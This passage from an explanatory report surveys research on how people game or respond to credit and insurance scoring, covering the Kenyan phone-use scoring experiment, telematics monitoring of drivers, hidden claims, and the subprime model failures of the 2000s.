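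Subprime car loans, made to people with poor credit, have less of this protection. According to NBER's *Why Subprime Auto Loans Default*, a summary of research by William Adams, Liran Einav and Jonathan Levin, the average loan was around $11,000 and more than half defaulted, mostly within a year. Castellanos and colleagues list an elasticity of 2.2 for this research, compared with 0.20 for their own. An elasticity of 2.2 means that a 1% increase in the interest rate (from 25% to 25.25%, say) raises the number of defaults by 2.2%.

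Such a large elasticity is hard to apply to the whole life of a loan. If half of borrowers default when the interest rate is 25%, it implies that one more point of interest adds 4.4 points of default. A lender that charged a point of interest for each point of predicted default would never reach a stable rate. But the same elasticity implies that cutting the interest rate to 15% would prevent nearly nine in ten defaults, which is hard to believe. Adams, Einav and Levin's estimate of the effect of loan size is easier to use. They estimate that another $1,000 of debt makes a given borrower 16% more likely to default.

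## Field experiments on people who know they are being scored

A lender that sets interest rates at random can learn how rates affect repayment, but not how far people will change their data to get a better rate, because a random rate doesn't depend on their data. Researchers in Kenya measured that response by paying people according to how they used their phones. An insurer in Asia ran a trial that recorded how people drove when they knew they were being monitored.

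### A phone app that imitates a lender

Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that calculate a credit score from how the applicant uses the phone. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2018 estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. It also cites a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's formula, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

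The researchers built their own app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of texts sent in the evening. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards based on its predictions of people's characteristics, including their income and whether they had scored above the median on an intelligence test.

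The app gave participants different tasks in different weeks:

- In control weeks, they received a fixed payment however they used their phones.
- In other weeks, they received a randomly chosen reward for a single behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. A few participants instead lost money each time they did something.
- In the last weeks of the study, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only this offer. Others also saw the formula and could try out different behaviors in a calculator.

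The researchers used the first two kinds of week to estimate how hard each behavior was to change. They used the third to compare an ordinary prediction rule with one that accounted for gaming.

### Putting the response inside the loss

Both rules are linear. A person with behaviors x₁, x₂ and so on receives

π = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

and the aim is to bring π as close as possible to y, the amount she should receive given her actual income or other characteristic. Björkegren and colleagues assume that a behavior gets harder to change the further it moves, so that a change of d in behavior k costs cₖd²/2. The last unit of change then costs cₖd, and a person who wants the most money for the least trouble stops when this equals the reward, βₖ. Her behavior has then moved by

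d = βₖ/cₖ.

An ordinary regression finds the β's that minimize the average of (y − π)² given people's natural behavior. The "strategy-robust" rule minimizes the same error after replacing each xₖ with xₖ + βₖ/cₖ, the behavior the rule would cause. This method searches for the performatively optimal rule, using the costs c in place of the unknown distribution map.

In this invented example, a lender wants to match credit limits to income and looks at customers' texts and calls. Each customer sends either one more or one fewer text a day than average and, separately, makes either one more or one fewer call. The right limit is $2.40 higher for each extra text and $1.80 higher for each extra call. An ordinary regression on the old data gives these numbers and fits perfectly.

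Half of the customers then start gaming the rule. For them, c is $0.50 for texts and $2 for calls. Each sends 2.40/0.50 = 4.8 extra texts and makes 1.80/2 = 0.9 extra calls a day, which raises her limit by $13.14. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is now $9.29. It would have been $3.00 if the lender had ignored the data and given everybody the same limit.

The strategy-robust rule adds $0.80 to a customer's limit for each text and $1.20 for each call, and subtracts $1 from everybody's limit. A customer who games the rule gains only $2, and the typical error is $1.98. Texts are the better predictor in the old data, but the rule gives them less weight than calls because they are easier to fake.

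Gaming can make a rule less accurate because people differ in how well they do it. If every customer gamed the first rule equally well, every limit would rise by $13.14. The lender could subtract that amount from each limit and be as accurate as before, though each customer would have wasted $6.57 of effort. But gaming can help the lender if the people who should get more money are better at it. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations of this case, the ordinary rule's average squared error fell from 24.6 to 20.5 once people responded, and the robust rule's error was 10.4.

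The ordinary rule in the Kenyan experiment was a LASSO, a regression that penalizes large coefficients and so drops weak predictors. This penalty doesn't protect against gaming. In the example, it would shrink both coefficients by the same amount and drop calls first, leaving the lender to rely on the behavior that is easier to fake.

Retraining can overshoot here too. In another simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, refitting to data from only the latest round left squared errors above 1,000. Refitting to data from all past rounds eventually reduced the error to 7.2, close to the robust rule's 6.9.

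### Which behaviors people changed

Texting was the easiest behavior to change. A reward of one cent per text was estimated to lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week. One cent per call would produce about two more outgoing calls or about one more incoming call, since people have less control over who calls them. Complicated measures, such as the day-to-day variation in the number of texts, were harder to change than simple counts. The average length of a call hardly responded at all. However, the method deliberately pushes uncertain estimates toward "impossible to change", so the highest cost estimates are imprecise.

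Some behaviors, including the phone's average battery level, predicted income or intelligence relatively well but were easy to fake. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier to change their behavior, and the person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as the person at the 10th.

Under the ordinary rule for income, people earned 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 cents for each text received, and lost 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule barely changed the reward for calls, cut the deduction for sending texts to about 0.11 cents, stopped counting texts received, and added a deduction for evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

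When participants saw the formulas, three quarters of the estimated changes in their behavior across all the rules went in the rewarded direction, though only a sixth of all the changes were both in that direction and statistically significant. When participants had to guess the formula, only 38.5% of the changes went in the rewarded direction, which is worse than chance. For example, a person trying to look rich might well send more texts without knowing that the app would deduct money for them.

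### What disclosure cost

Pooled over eight characteristics, the errors were as follows.

| Typical error in payment | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behavior in control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Forecast for a disclosed formula | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If a decision-maker who has to publish the formula switches to a robust rule, the error rises only from $3.78 to $4.13, or 9.3%. Björkegren and colleagues call this increase the equilibrium cost of transparency because the comparison uses the rule designed for each regime.

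These figures are higher than those in the 2023 version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*. It put the loss from disclosure at 17% for the ordinary rule and 6% for the robust one, and the equilibrium loss at less than 8%. The 6% compared the robust rule with its own secret version. That comparison gives 11% on the newer numbers, so the 9.3% updates the "less than 8%" rather than the 6%.

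The robust rule's advantage under disclosure, about 11%, is better established than the loss of accuracy from disclosure itself. Some participants had earlier been rewarded for the same behaviors that the final rules used, and might have learned from that. The August 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* repeats the comparison without them. The robust rule still has the lower error when both formulas are public, $4.11 against $4.68. But the ordinary rule's error is $5.12 when it is secret, higher than when it is disclosed. The 23% loss from disclosure therefore depends on which participants are counted, though the secret figure, with a standard error of $0.45, is too imprecise to show that disclosure helps.

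The researchers also favored characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are sensitive to gaming, so the average rule might lose less from disclosure. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was $0.19 and not statistically significant.

Phone use initially explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so a rule based on it is about 1.5% more accurate than paying everyone the same amount. A rule that loses 23% of its accuracy is worse than a flat payment unless it originally explained more than a third of the variation. Some other characteristics, such as the number of texts people sent in their first week, may have been easier to predict.

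The possible gain from gaming was also much smaller than the advertised $10. Fifty extra calls in a week would earn a participant about 31 cents under the ordinary income rule. Given the estimated costs of gaming, the best response to that rule was worth about five cents to a typical participant. Much of the damage therefore probably came from a minority who responded far more strongly. When the researchers removed unexplained differences in participants' gaming ability from their model, it ranked the disclosed rules no better than a model in which nobody responded.

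### Cheaper defenses

A lender could leave out the behaviors that are easiest to change and fit an ordinary rule to the rest. The appendix simulates this using the costs measured in Kenya. For income, leaving out the more easily changed half of the behaviors lowers the predicted error under disclosure from $3.88 to $3.60, almost as low as the robust rule's $3.59. For intelligence, leaving them out doesn't help, but the robust rule improves on the ordinary one by only about a cent.

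The lender still has to know which behaviors to leave out. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of changing each behavior. But a robust income rule built from them captured about four fifths of the predicted improvement, so a rough idea of what people can fake may be enough to avoid the worst rules.

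Retraining was less dependable in the simulations based on the Kenyan costs. The refitted rules nearly caught up with the robust ones after about four rounds, but then became less accurate. The rule for intelligence eventually did worse than it had before any retraining.

### Drivers with a monitor in the car

The responses in Kenya were gaming, since sending more texts doesn't raise anybody's income, but a monitored driver may actually drive more safely. *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* (Lee, Li and Liu, 2025) describes a year-long randomized trial of this that an insurer ran with a major Asian car rental firm. Drivers drove less harshly while a device monitored them, and those whose usual driving was riskiest changed the most.

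If monitoring reduces harsh braking most among the drivers who do it most, it hides differences that the insurer installed the device to find. Suppose four drivers normally brake harshly 2, 6, 10 and 14 times a week, and half as often when monitored. The insurer knows that monitoring reduces harsh braking by an average of four events a week, so it adds four to every driver's count. The adjusted counts are 5, 7, 9 and 11, so the gaps between drivers are still half their normal size.

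| Driver | Usual braking | Monitored | Monitored, plus 4 | Monitored, times 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Cara | 10 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Dan | 14 | 7 | 11 | 14 |

The average is now right, but the gap between Ann and Dan is six events instead of twelve. If each weekly event adds $50 to expected yearly claims, the insurer charges Ann $150 too much and Dan $150 too little. If the insurer offered a discount to drivers with fewer than four events and added a surcharge for those with more than twelve, nobody would get either, although Ann should get the discount and Dan the surcharge.

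Lee and colleagues found that this mistake can more than double the share of drivers an insurer misclassifies, even if the insurer knows that people drive better when monitored. Classifying drivers from the monitoring data is then less effective than the traditional method based on customer profiles. It also becomes sensitive to which customers agree to take part.

Lee and colleagues suggest a correction based on a pilot study that estimates how the effect of monitoring varies with a driver's usual behavior. In the example, the insurer would learn from the pilot that monitoring halves harsh braking, and would double each count instead of adding four. They found that with this kind of adjustment, monitoring can classify drivers better than profiles do.

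Correcting the counts by doubling them also doubles the effect of chance. If a driver's count varies as much from week to week under monitoring as it did before, the insurer needs four times as many weeks of data to tell Ann from Dan as reliably as it could from their usual driving. If monitoring made Dan brake as gently as Ann, no adjustment to the counts could separate them. The pilot also needs some measure of how people drive when they don't think anybody is watching, which is hard to get if the insurer has to tell customers about the device.

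Usual driving may be the wrong thing to predict, since monitoring can change how people drive afterward. Most drivers in the trial kept some of their gentler habits after the device was switched off. If Dan settles at 10 events a week, his future claims are $500 a year, but a premium based on his old driving would be $700. Other drivers became riskier than before. Lee and colleagues describe this as crowding out, in which the device replaces some of a driver's own reasons for being careful, and those reasons don't fully return once it is gone. An insurer that monitors customers for a few months and then sets their premiums for years needs to know which customers will stay gentler and which will become riskier.

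### From the experiments to real lenders and insurers

Random assignment let both experiments separate changes in behavior from existing differences between people. Real programs usually mix the two. *Buying Data from Consumers* describes a program in which new customers of a US car insurer choose whether to plug in a device for up to six months.

The Kenyan experiment could understate gaming at a real lender that disclosed its formula, at least among applicants near the lender's cutoff. The experiment's rewards were small and rose smoothly with behavior, so participants had much less reason to game than an applicant just below a cutoff. They also had only a week to respond to each offer, while professional fraudsters can spend months on one lender's formula and sell what they learn. On the other hand, the app put the formula on participants' screens, and many borrowers would never read a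 lender's formula.

Neither experiment tested how well a score predicts a firm's losses once people respond to it. The Kenyan participants had no loans to repay. Harsh driving is a sign of risk, but a drop in harsh braking may not reduce claims by the same proportion.

The Kenyan experiment nonetheless comes closer to measuring a distribution map than the credit simulations do. Its random rewards show how behavior changes when one weight in the rule changes, and the cost model extends this to untried rules, with mixed accuracy. The predicted error for the disclosed robust rules was $4.02, close to the actual $4.13, but the forecast of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rules was far too high. The ranking was still right, so the method steered the researchers away from bad rules, although it didn't accurately predict how bad they would be.

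The app followed people for weeks, but a real lender might see each applicant only once. Björkegren and colleagues checked whether this matters by repeatedly drawing one rewarded week per participant and estimating the costs from those weeks alone. Averaged over many draws, the estimates were almost identical to the originals, though a single draw would be noisier. A lender could therefore vary small rewards among its applicants and see within weeks which data the applicants change, but it would have to wait until the loans ended to learn whether those changes affect repayment.

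## How policyholders respond to premiums, monitoring and no-claims discounts

Insurers rarely set prices at random, so most of the evidence on policyholders is observational. Drivers choose whether to accept a monitoring device, which accidents to report and what to tell the insurer about themselves, so researchers have to separate changes in behavior from differences between the drivers who make each choice.

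### Safer driving while the device is plugged in

*Buying Data from Consumers*, by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, covers more than a million drivers who bought insurance from a large US company in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug in a device that tracked mileage, speed, night driving and harsh braking for up to six months. Those who agreed got a small discount, and their driving score affected what they paid at renewal.

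Jin and Vasserman's data don't show how customers' claims changed before they joined the company, so the researchers compared each monitored driver's claims during monitoring with the same driver's claims afterward. They subtracted the change among unmonitored customers to allow for general trends. After the device was removed, monitored drivers' claims rose by 0.009 per six months relative to unmonitored customers' claims. During monitoring, their claims had been 23% below their usual level. The device was in the car for an average of 142 days, so a full six months of monitoring would imply a reduction of about 30%. The researchers found no such difference when they repeated the comparison on later periods, when nobody was monitored.

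The study counted only liability claims, which involve another party, so it is unlikely that drivers were simply not reporting their accidents. Their risk did fall, but most or all of the improvement was temporary. An insurer that refits its model to the monitored months would therefore set later premiums too low. If drivers who normally make 100 claims make 70 while monitored, a premium based on those months has to rise by about 43% to cover the same drivers later.

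The 30% estimate applies to volunteers, and people who refuse a device may be less able to change how they drive. The estimate could also be too low for the volunteers themselves, because it compares claims during and after monitoring. Any improvement that lasts after monitoring ends would be missed and mistaken for safer people having volunteered. In the randomized trial in Asia, most drivers did keep some of their gentler habits after monitoring ended. Jin and Vasserman looked for lasting improvement using drivers' earlier speeding violations and found no clear sign of it.

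### Who volunteers, and who gains

During the first six months, monitored drivers averaged 0.014 fewer claims each than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. The change in driving under monitoring explains 0.009 of that difference, or 64%. The remaining 0.005 arose because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer for monitoring, which economists call advantageous selection, the reverse of adverse selection.

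The scores still predicted claims after the device was removed. In the next six months, the fifth of drivers with the best scores had 60% fewer claims than the unmonitored group, and the fifth with the worst scores had 40% more. A driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims, after controlling for everything else the insurer knew. Monitoring may still have narrowed the differences between drivers, as it did in the Asian trial.

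In theory, a program like this can unravel. The safest drivers volunteer first, which raises the average cost of insuring everyone else. The insurer raises the price for unmonitored drivers, the next-safest group volunteers to escape the increase, and so on until only the riskiest drivers remain unmonitored. In practice, only 10% to 20% of drivers completed monitoring. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would have to expect a gain of $93 to accept monitoring. The insurer also kept its prices for unmonitored drivers unchanged, and many of them would have left for competitors if it had added a large surcharge.

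The researchers used a model of customers' choices to simulate the same market without the program.

| Effect of offering monitoring | Dollars per customer per year |
|---|---|
| Customers | +11.60 |
| The insurer | +7.90 |
| Its competitors | −6.20 |
| Total | +13.30 |

These are averages over all customers, including those who refused the device. The insurer's profit rose by 24%, partly because it attracted good drivers from its competitors. If monitoring had revealed who was safe without making anybody safer, the total gain would have been only $4.80.

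If the insurer discovers that a driver is 30% safer than expected, it can offer her a discount much smaller than 30% and still keep her, because no competitor has seen her score. In the simulations, a rule forcing the insurer to share scores with competitors left customers worse off. The insurer had less to gain from monitoring, so it offered smaller rewards for joining and fewer drivers joined. A later abstract of *Buying Data from Consumers* still includes both this result and the 30% fall in risk.

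### Whether feedback makes people better drivers

Claims are too rare to show how a person's driving changes from week to week, so other researchers have used readings from the monitoring device. In *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019) studied a US program in which hard braking fell by an average of 21% over six months. Mileage, which is harder to reduce because people still have to get to work, did not fall.

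The 2017 manuscript *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* shows how selection can exaggerate such results. About 30% of the 135,540 customers joined the program, which beeped at every hard brake and gave them a provisional discount after 75 days. They averaged 5.5 hard brakes a day in the first week and fewer than 3 in the last. But about 35% had left by then, including 15% in the two weeks when the insurer updated their discounts, and those who left at that point tended to brake harder. The average driving score rose by 5.8 points over the six months, but by only 3.9 points among those who stayed, so about a third of the apparent improvement came from people leaving the program.

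The 21% figure comes from comparing the same drivers over time, which deals with much of this problem. But the study has no readings from before the device was installed, so it misses any improvement on the first day and can't rule out that some drivers would have improved anyway as they got used to a new car or route.

The insurer gave these drivers a permanent discount averaging 12%. That is a good bargain for the insurer if the discount attracts and keeps people who were already safe drivers, but a worse one if drivers brake gently for six months and then return to their old habits. After a year, 86% of participants renewed, compared with 77% of other customers. Soleymanian and colleagues couldn't check whether participants returned to their old habits, because the readings stopped when the device was removed.

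Financial rewards seem to improve driving more than feedback does. Drivers in the US program improved more in states with higher premiums, where a percentage discount is worth more. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (2025) studied a European insurer whose app gave feedback but no financial reward. Most of its 498 new customers soon stopped opening the app. Of the 212 with enough data, 30 showed a lasting improvement. That count may be too high, because the study's statistical test was loose enough that chance alone could have produced up to about 21 upward trends if nobody's driving had changed.

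The same paper describes a 2011 field experiment by Bolderdijk and colleagues, in which young drivers sped a little less while they were paid to keep to the limit. Their speeding increased again when the payments ended.

More favorable results often come from the people who respond best. In *Study*, by CMT, which sells telematics, the riskiest drivers who used their apps the most reduced speeding by 27% and hard braking by 9% between the first month and the third. But motivated people may both use the app and drive better. Drivers selected for a bad first month also tend to look better later, because part of a bad month is bad luck. Randomized studies are more convincing. *One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (2026) cites trials with financial incentives among its evidence that feedback can change measured driving.

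A Maryland report found that most drivers enrolled in telematics there did not pay lower premiums (cited in DeLong, 2025, *Insurance Companies Claim Telematics Will Save You Money on Auto Insurance*).

### Small accidents that nobody reports

Long before telematics, insurers rewarded careful driving with no-claims discounts, which drivers lose after making a claim. These discounts are a form of experience rating, which means setting premiums by a customer's past claims. Robinson and Zheng (2010), in *Moral hazard, insurance claims, and repeated insurance contracts*, point out that experience rating encourages drivers to avoid accidents, but also to hide the ones they have.

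Take a driver with a $250 deductible who will pay an extra $150 a year for three years if he makes a claim. A claim for a loss of L dollars brings him L − 250 and costs him 450 in higher premiums. He gains from claiming only if

L − 250 > 450,

so he should pay for any damage up to $700 himself. (This ignores interest, and the chance that he has another accident in the meantime.)

Suppose 1,000 such drivers have 100 accidents a year, and the surcharge doesn't change how anybody drives. Twenty accidents cost less than $250, 25 cost between $250 and $700, with an average of $450, and 55 cost more than $700, with an average of $3,000.

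| | No surcharge | With surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 100 | 100 |
| Claims | 80 | 55 |
| Average payment per claim | $1,953 | $2,750 |
| Total payments | $156,250 | $151,250 |

The number of claims falls by 31%, but total payments fall by only 3%. An actuary who multiplies claim frequency by average claim size still gets the right pure premium for the group, because the average claim grows as the small ones disappear. But a regulator who judged road safety by the number of claims would wrongly conclude that it had improved greatly.

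Real surcharges can give drivers reason not to report much larger losses. At the insurer studied in *Buying Data from Consumers*, a recent claim raised the renewal price by 10% to 50%, and the average premium was $632 for six months. If the increase lasted three years and the deductible was $250, a driver paying the average premium would save money by not claiming for losses of up to about $630 with a 10% surcharge, or $2,150 with a 50% surcharge. Drivers can't avoid the surcharge by switching insurers, because claims also go into industry databases.

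Hiding a claim is gaming, because it improves the driver's record without improving his driving. Whether the insurer loses depends on the surcharge's purpose. In the example, for each accident hidden because of the surcharge, the insurer saves an average payment of $200 but loses $450 in surcharges. If people who have had a small accident cost $150 a year more to insure, the insurer is $250 worse off than if the driver had reported the accident. If the surcharge is mainly meant to discourage small claims, it has worked, and the insurer also avoids the expense of handling them.

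Claims records become less informative when drivers pay for repairs themselves to keep a no-claims discount. Some drivers with clean records have had accidents, while a driver who can't find $600 for a repair has to claim for damage that a richer driver would have paid for without telling the insurer. The next model trained on these records may then rate people who are short of cash as worse drivers than they are.

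*Ex Post Moral Hazard in Automobile Insurance Markets with Experience Rating* (Gong, 2017) estimates from policy records in China that drivers did not report 24% of accidents, but that these made up only about 5% of losses by value. The average hidden accident therefore cost about a sixth as much as the average reported one, as one would expect if drivers hide the accidents that aren't worth claiming for. The records contain no unreported accidents, so the estimates depend on Gong's model of when drivers choose to claim.

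Other researchers have tested whether drivers respond to experience rating. A claim usually raises the cost of making another, so if drivers respond, the same person should make fewer claims just after a claim than just before it. Comparing different people gives the opposite pattern, because those who have claimed once tend to be riskier and claim again. The test has to separate drivers' responses to the higher cost from differences in risk between drivers.

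*Dynamic Moral Hazard* uses a Canadian survey that recorded both reported and unreported accidents, and summarizes the earlier results. Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet found little evidence of a response in France. Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil found one in the Netherlands, but at least part of it was drivers not claiming for losses. Dionne and colleagues also found a response in Quebec, where they studied demerit points for traffic offenses. A fall in demerit points is better evidence of safer driving than a fall in claims, because drivers can't choose to leave a ticket off their record.

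### Wrong mileage, addresses and main drivers

Customers can also lower their premiums by giving the insurer false information. There are few reliable figures on how many do this, partly because an insurer may have no reason to investigate until there is a claim. US insurers check information about drivers, vehicles and locations against public and industry databases, but they can't look up how far someone will drive next year, so mileage is easier to falsify.

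A false answer costs the insurer more when the detail strongly affects claims. Chan, Tseung and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mining of Telematics Data*, used data from over 1,600 tracking devices in Romania and found that expected claims rise roughly with the square root of distance driven. Somebody who reports 8,000 miles a year but drives 16,000 therefore has expected claims about 41% higher than somebody who drives 8,000. If the pure premium for 8,000 miles is $300, the insurer collects about $124 too little. If half of the drivers who report 8,000 miles actually drive 16,000, the insurer will raise the pure premium for the whole group to $362 when it next refits its model, and the honest half will each pay $62 a year more because of the others' false answers.

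Charging in proportion to miles gives drivers more reason to underreport their mileage. An insurer that did this would charge $600 for 16,000 miles, so a driver who reported only 8,000 would save $300, although the extra miles add only $124 to expected claims.

Naming the wrong main driver can save far more. If each claim costs $3,000, the 17-year-old man in Chalk and colleagues' simulated data had a pure premium of about $698, compared with $150 for a baseline driver. If his mother is a baseline driver and names herself as the main driver of a car that he mainly drives, the pure premium is about $548 too low. If this happens on one in 50 policies for drivers like her, refitting the model adds about $11 to the pure premium of every policy in that group.

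Both kinds of false answer are gaming, and the insurer loses money on them mainly until it refits its model.

But the details policyholders report can mislead an insurer even when they are true. Chan and colleagues found that the region where a policyholder reported living was a poor guide to risk if he often drove elsewhere, sometimes in another country. An insurer that finds unexpectedly many city accidents among suburban customers can't tell from its claims file whether they gave false addresses or commute to the city. Location data from the car would give the insurer a better measure of risk in both cases.

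### The premium spiral at Harvard

Customers can make an insurer's predictions wrong by leaving, even if they hide nothing and otherwise behave as before. In *Paying for Health Insurance* (1998), the economists David Cutler and Sarah Reber studied what happened when Harvard University changed how it paid for its employees' health insurance.

Harvard offered its employees several health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which kept costs down by restricting the choice of doctors, and a more expensive preferred provider organization (PPO), which gave members more choice. Harvard had been contributing more toward the PPO than toward the HMOs. In 1995 it began contributing the same amount to every plan, so employees who wanted the PPO had to pay the full difference in premiums.

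Some members left the PPO for an HMO. They tended to be younger and cheaper to insure than those who stayed, so the PPO's average cost rose. Its premium then went up, more of its healthier members left, and by 1997 the plan had closed.

Cutler and Reber estimated that a 1% increase in the premium initially reduced a plan's membership by about 2%. After selection had affected later premiums, the loss was about three times as large. A firm that estimated demand from the first year alone would greatly underestimate how many customers it would eventually lose by raising its price.

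A health plan can lose all its members if it sets its premium each year at the average cost of its current members. In an invented example, a plan has 300 members. A third cost $2,000 a year, a third $4,000 and a third $6,000. They would pay up to $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 extra, respectively, to stay in the plan rather than join an HMO whose premium is fixed at $2,500.

| Year | Members | Premium | Extra cost over the HMO | Who leaves |
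|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | $4,000 | $1,500 | the cheapest third |
| 2 | 200 | $5,000 | $2,500 | the middle third |
| 3 | 100 | $6,000 | $3,500 | everybody else |

Each premium is an accurate estimate of the current members' average cost, but charging it leads those with lower costs to leave, which raises the average for those who remain. Better predictions of average cost would not save the plan, because no premium would both cover its costs and keep any members.

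The PPO at Harvard lost its business there because of adverse selection. Cutler and Reber estimate the resulting loss to employees at a few percent of health spending. Harvard gained from stronger competition between plans, which lowered its premiums by nearly 10% relative to those in the Boston area.

A subsidy can prevent such a spiral. In the invented plan, if the employer paid just over $500 a year toward each PPO membership, the extra cost would remain below $1,000 and all 300 members would stay. Harvard's old contribution rule had protected its PPO in the same way.

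## How lenders and borrowers adapt to credit scores

A mortgage lender that plans to sell a loan has little reason to learn anything about the borrower that the buyer can't check. US lenders sold about 30% of their new subprime mortgages in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. They pooled the loans and sold investors claims on the payments, which is called securitization. Investors and rating agencies estimated defaults from a few recorded facts, mainly the size of the loan relative to the home's value and the borrower's FICO score. FICO scores usually lie between 500 and 800, and safer borrowers have higher scores.

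Default models badly underestimated losses in the subprime crisis. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that this was partly because lenders changed how they chose borrowers once investors priced loans using only recorded information.

### What lenders stopped checking

A loan officer can find out things that never reach a data file, such as whether a borrower's job is secure or whether an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Economists call this soft information, as opposed to hard information such as a credit score, which a third party can verify. Collecting soft information takes time, and lenders profit from it only if they will bear the loss when a loan goes bad.

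In this invented example, 100 applicants have the same credit score, want the same loan and have no proof of income. Eighty of them have a 10% chance of default and the other 20 have a 50% chance. Interviewing an applicant costs $1,000 and reveals which group they belong to. If the lender keeps a loan to one of the riskier applicants, it loses an average of $15,000.

A lender that keeps all its loans spends $100,000 on interviews and avoids $300,000 in losses. If it sells 30% of its loans, picked at random, the interviews still save it $210,000. If it sells 85%, they save it only $45,000, so it stops interviewing and lends to all 100. (This ignores the profit on risky loans it could have sold, which makes interviews even less attractive.)

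After the lender stopped interviewing applicants, the default rate among its borrowers rose from 10% to 18%, although their recorded features were the same. Borrowers with a score of 600 used to be only those who had also passed an interview, but now they include everyone with that score who applies.

Investors who understand this will pay less for the loans, but the lower price won't lead lenders to resume interviews. A lender that still screened its applicants couldn't prove it, so it would get the same low price as other lenders.

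Interest rates came to depend more on the recorded facts, as we would expect if lenders had stopped using soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and 50% in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, especially at scores below 600, where an interview is most useful. This counts against the idea that cheaper funding simply led lenders to accept more risk knowingly. Lenders who could tell which borrowers were riskier would have charged them more, so rates would have spread out.

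### Applying an old model to new loans

Rajan and colleagues used records of about 2.9 million subprime home-purchase loans from 1997 to 2006. They fitted a logistic regression to the loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold relatively few of their loans. The regression used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had documented income and assets to predict default within two years. They applied the same formula to later loans.

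| Year of loan | Predicted default | Actual default | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 in 2001 to 636 in 2006. The defaults predicted by the old formula fell by about a third, while actual defaults doubled.

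Falling interest rates, rather than screening, may explain some of the gap. The formula uses a low interest rate as a sign of a safe borrower, and for a fully documented loan, a rate two points lower cuts the predicted odds of default by 37%. Mortgage rates generally fell after 2000, which would have lowered the predicted odds even if borrowers had stayed the same.

But the gap was widest for loans where soft information matters most. Among 2006 loans, the gap was about a third smaller for borrowers with credit scores 70 points higher. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year with the latest loans, the gap for 2006 was 20.1 points for borrowers with little or no documentation and 9.8 points for those with full documentation. As a check, they used only earlier loans to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000. The gap was about one point and not statistically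 significant, so the method doesn't produce large errors when lenders' incentives are stable.

Refitting reduced the overall gap from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 for 2006 loans. A gap remained because the refitted model pooled new loans with ones from years when lenders screened more carefully. A forecaster at the time would have done worse, because the model for 2006 used two years of outcomes for loans made in 2005, which weren't available until the end of 2007.

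### The effect of falling house prices

Falling house prices can't explain the model's earlier errors. They can increase defaults, since a borrower who can't pay can usually sell the house if it is worth more than the loan. But the model had already underpredicted defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, and a national index of house prices didn't show a two-year fall until August 2007. Falling prices also don't readily explain the difference between well and poorly documented loans, because lenders made both kinds in largely the same zip codes.

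For the later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. This cut the refitted model's gap from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006. By this measure, house prices account for about 40% of the gap in 2005 and 60% in 2006.

The true share due to house prices could be larger. The model's estimate of their effect comes from years when they mostly rose, and a fall may do more harm than an equal rise does good. The evidence that lenders changed their behavior is therefore strongest for loans made before 2005, when the errors were smaller.

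Rajan and colleagues also considered whether borrowers had inflated their credit scores before applying. An inflated score should drop soon after the loan, so they checked a second set of records that tracked borrowers' scores over time. Drops were more common among people with high scores, but the model's errors were largest for people with low scores. So inflated scores don't explain the errors, though some borrowers did inflate their scores, and by 2007 companies were openly helping them do it.

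### Renting a stranger's credit history

A credit card holder can add an authorized user, someone who may use the card but isn't liable for the debt. The card's history then appears on that person's credit report, including the years before he or she was added. Parents use this to help their children build a credit record.

From 2007, companies sold places on strangers' credit card accounts to raise the buyers' credit scores. This practice, known as piggybacking, is a form of gaming. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) report in *Credit Where None is Due* that customers paid $1,000 to $2,000 for a place, while the cardholder received about $200 a month. The customer got neither a card nor the account number.

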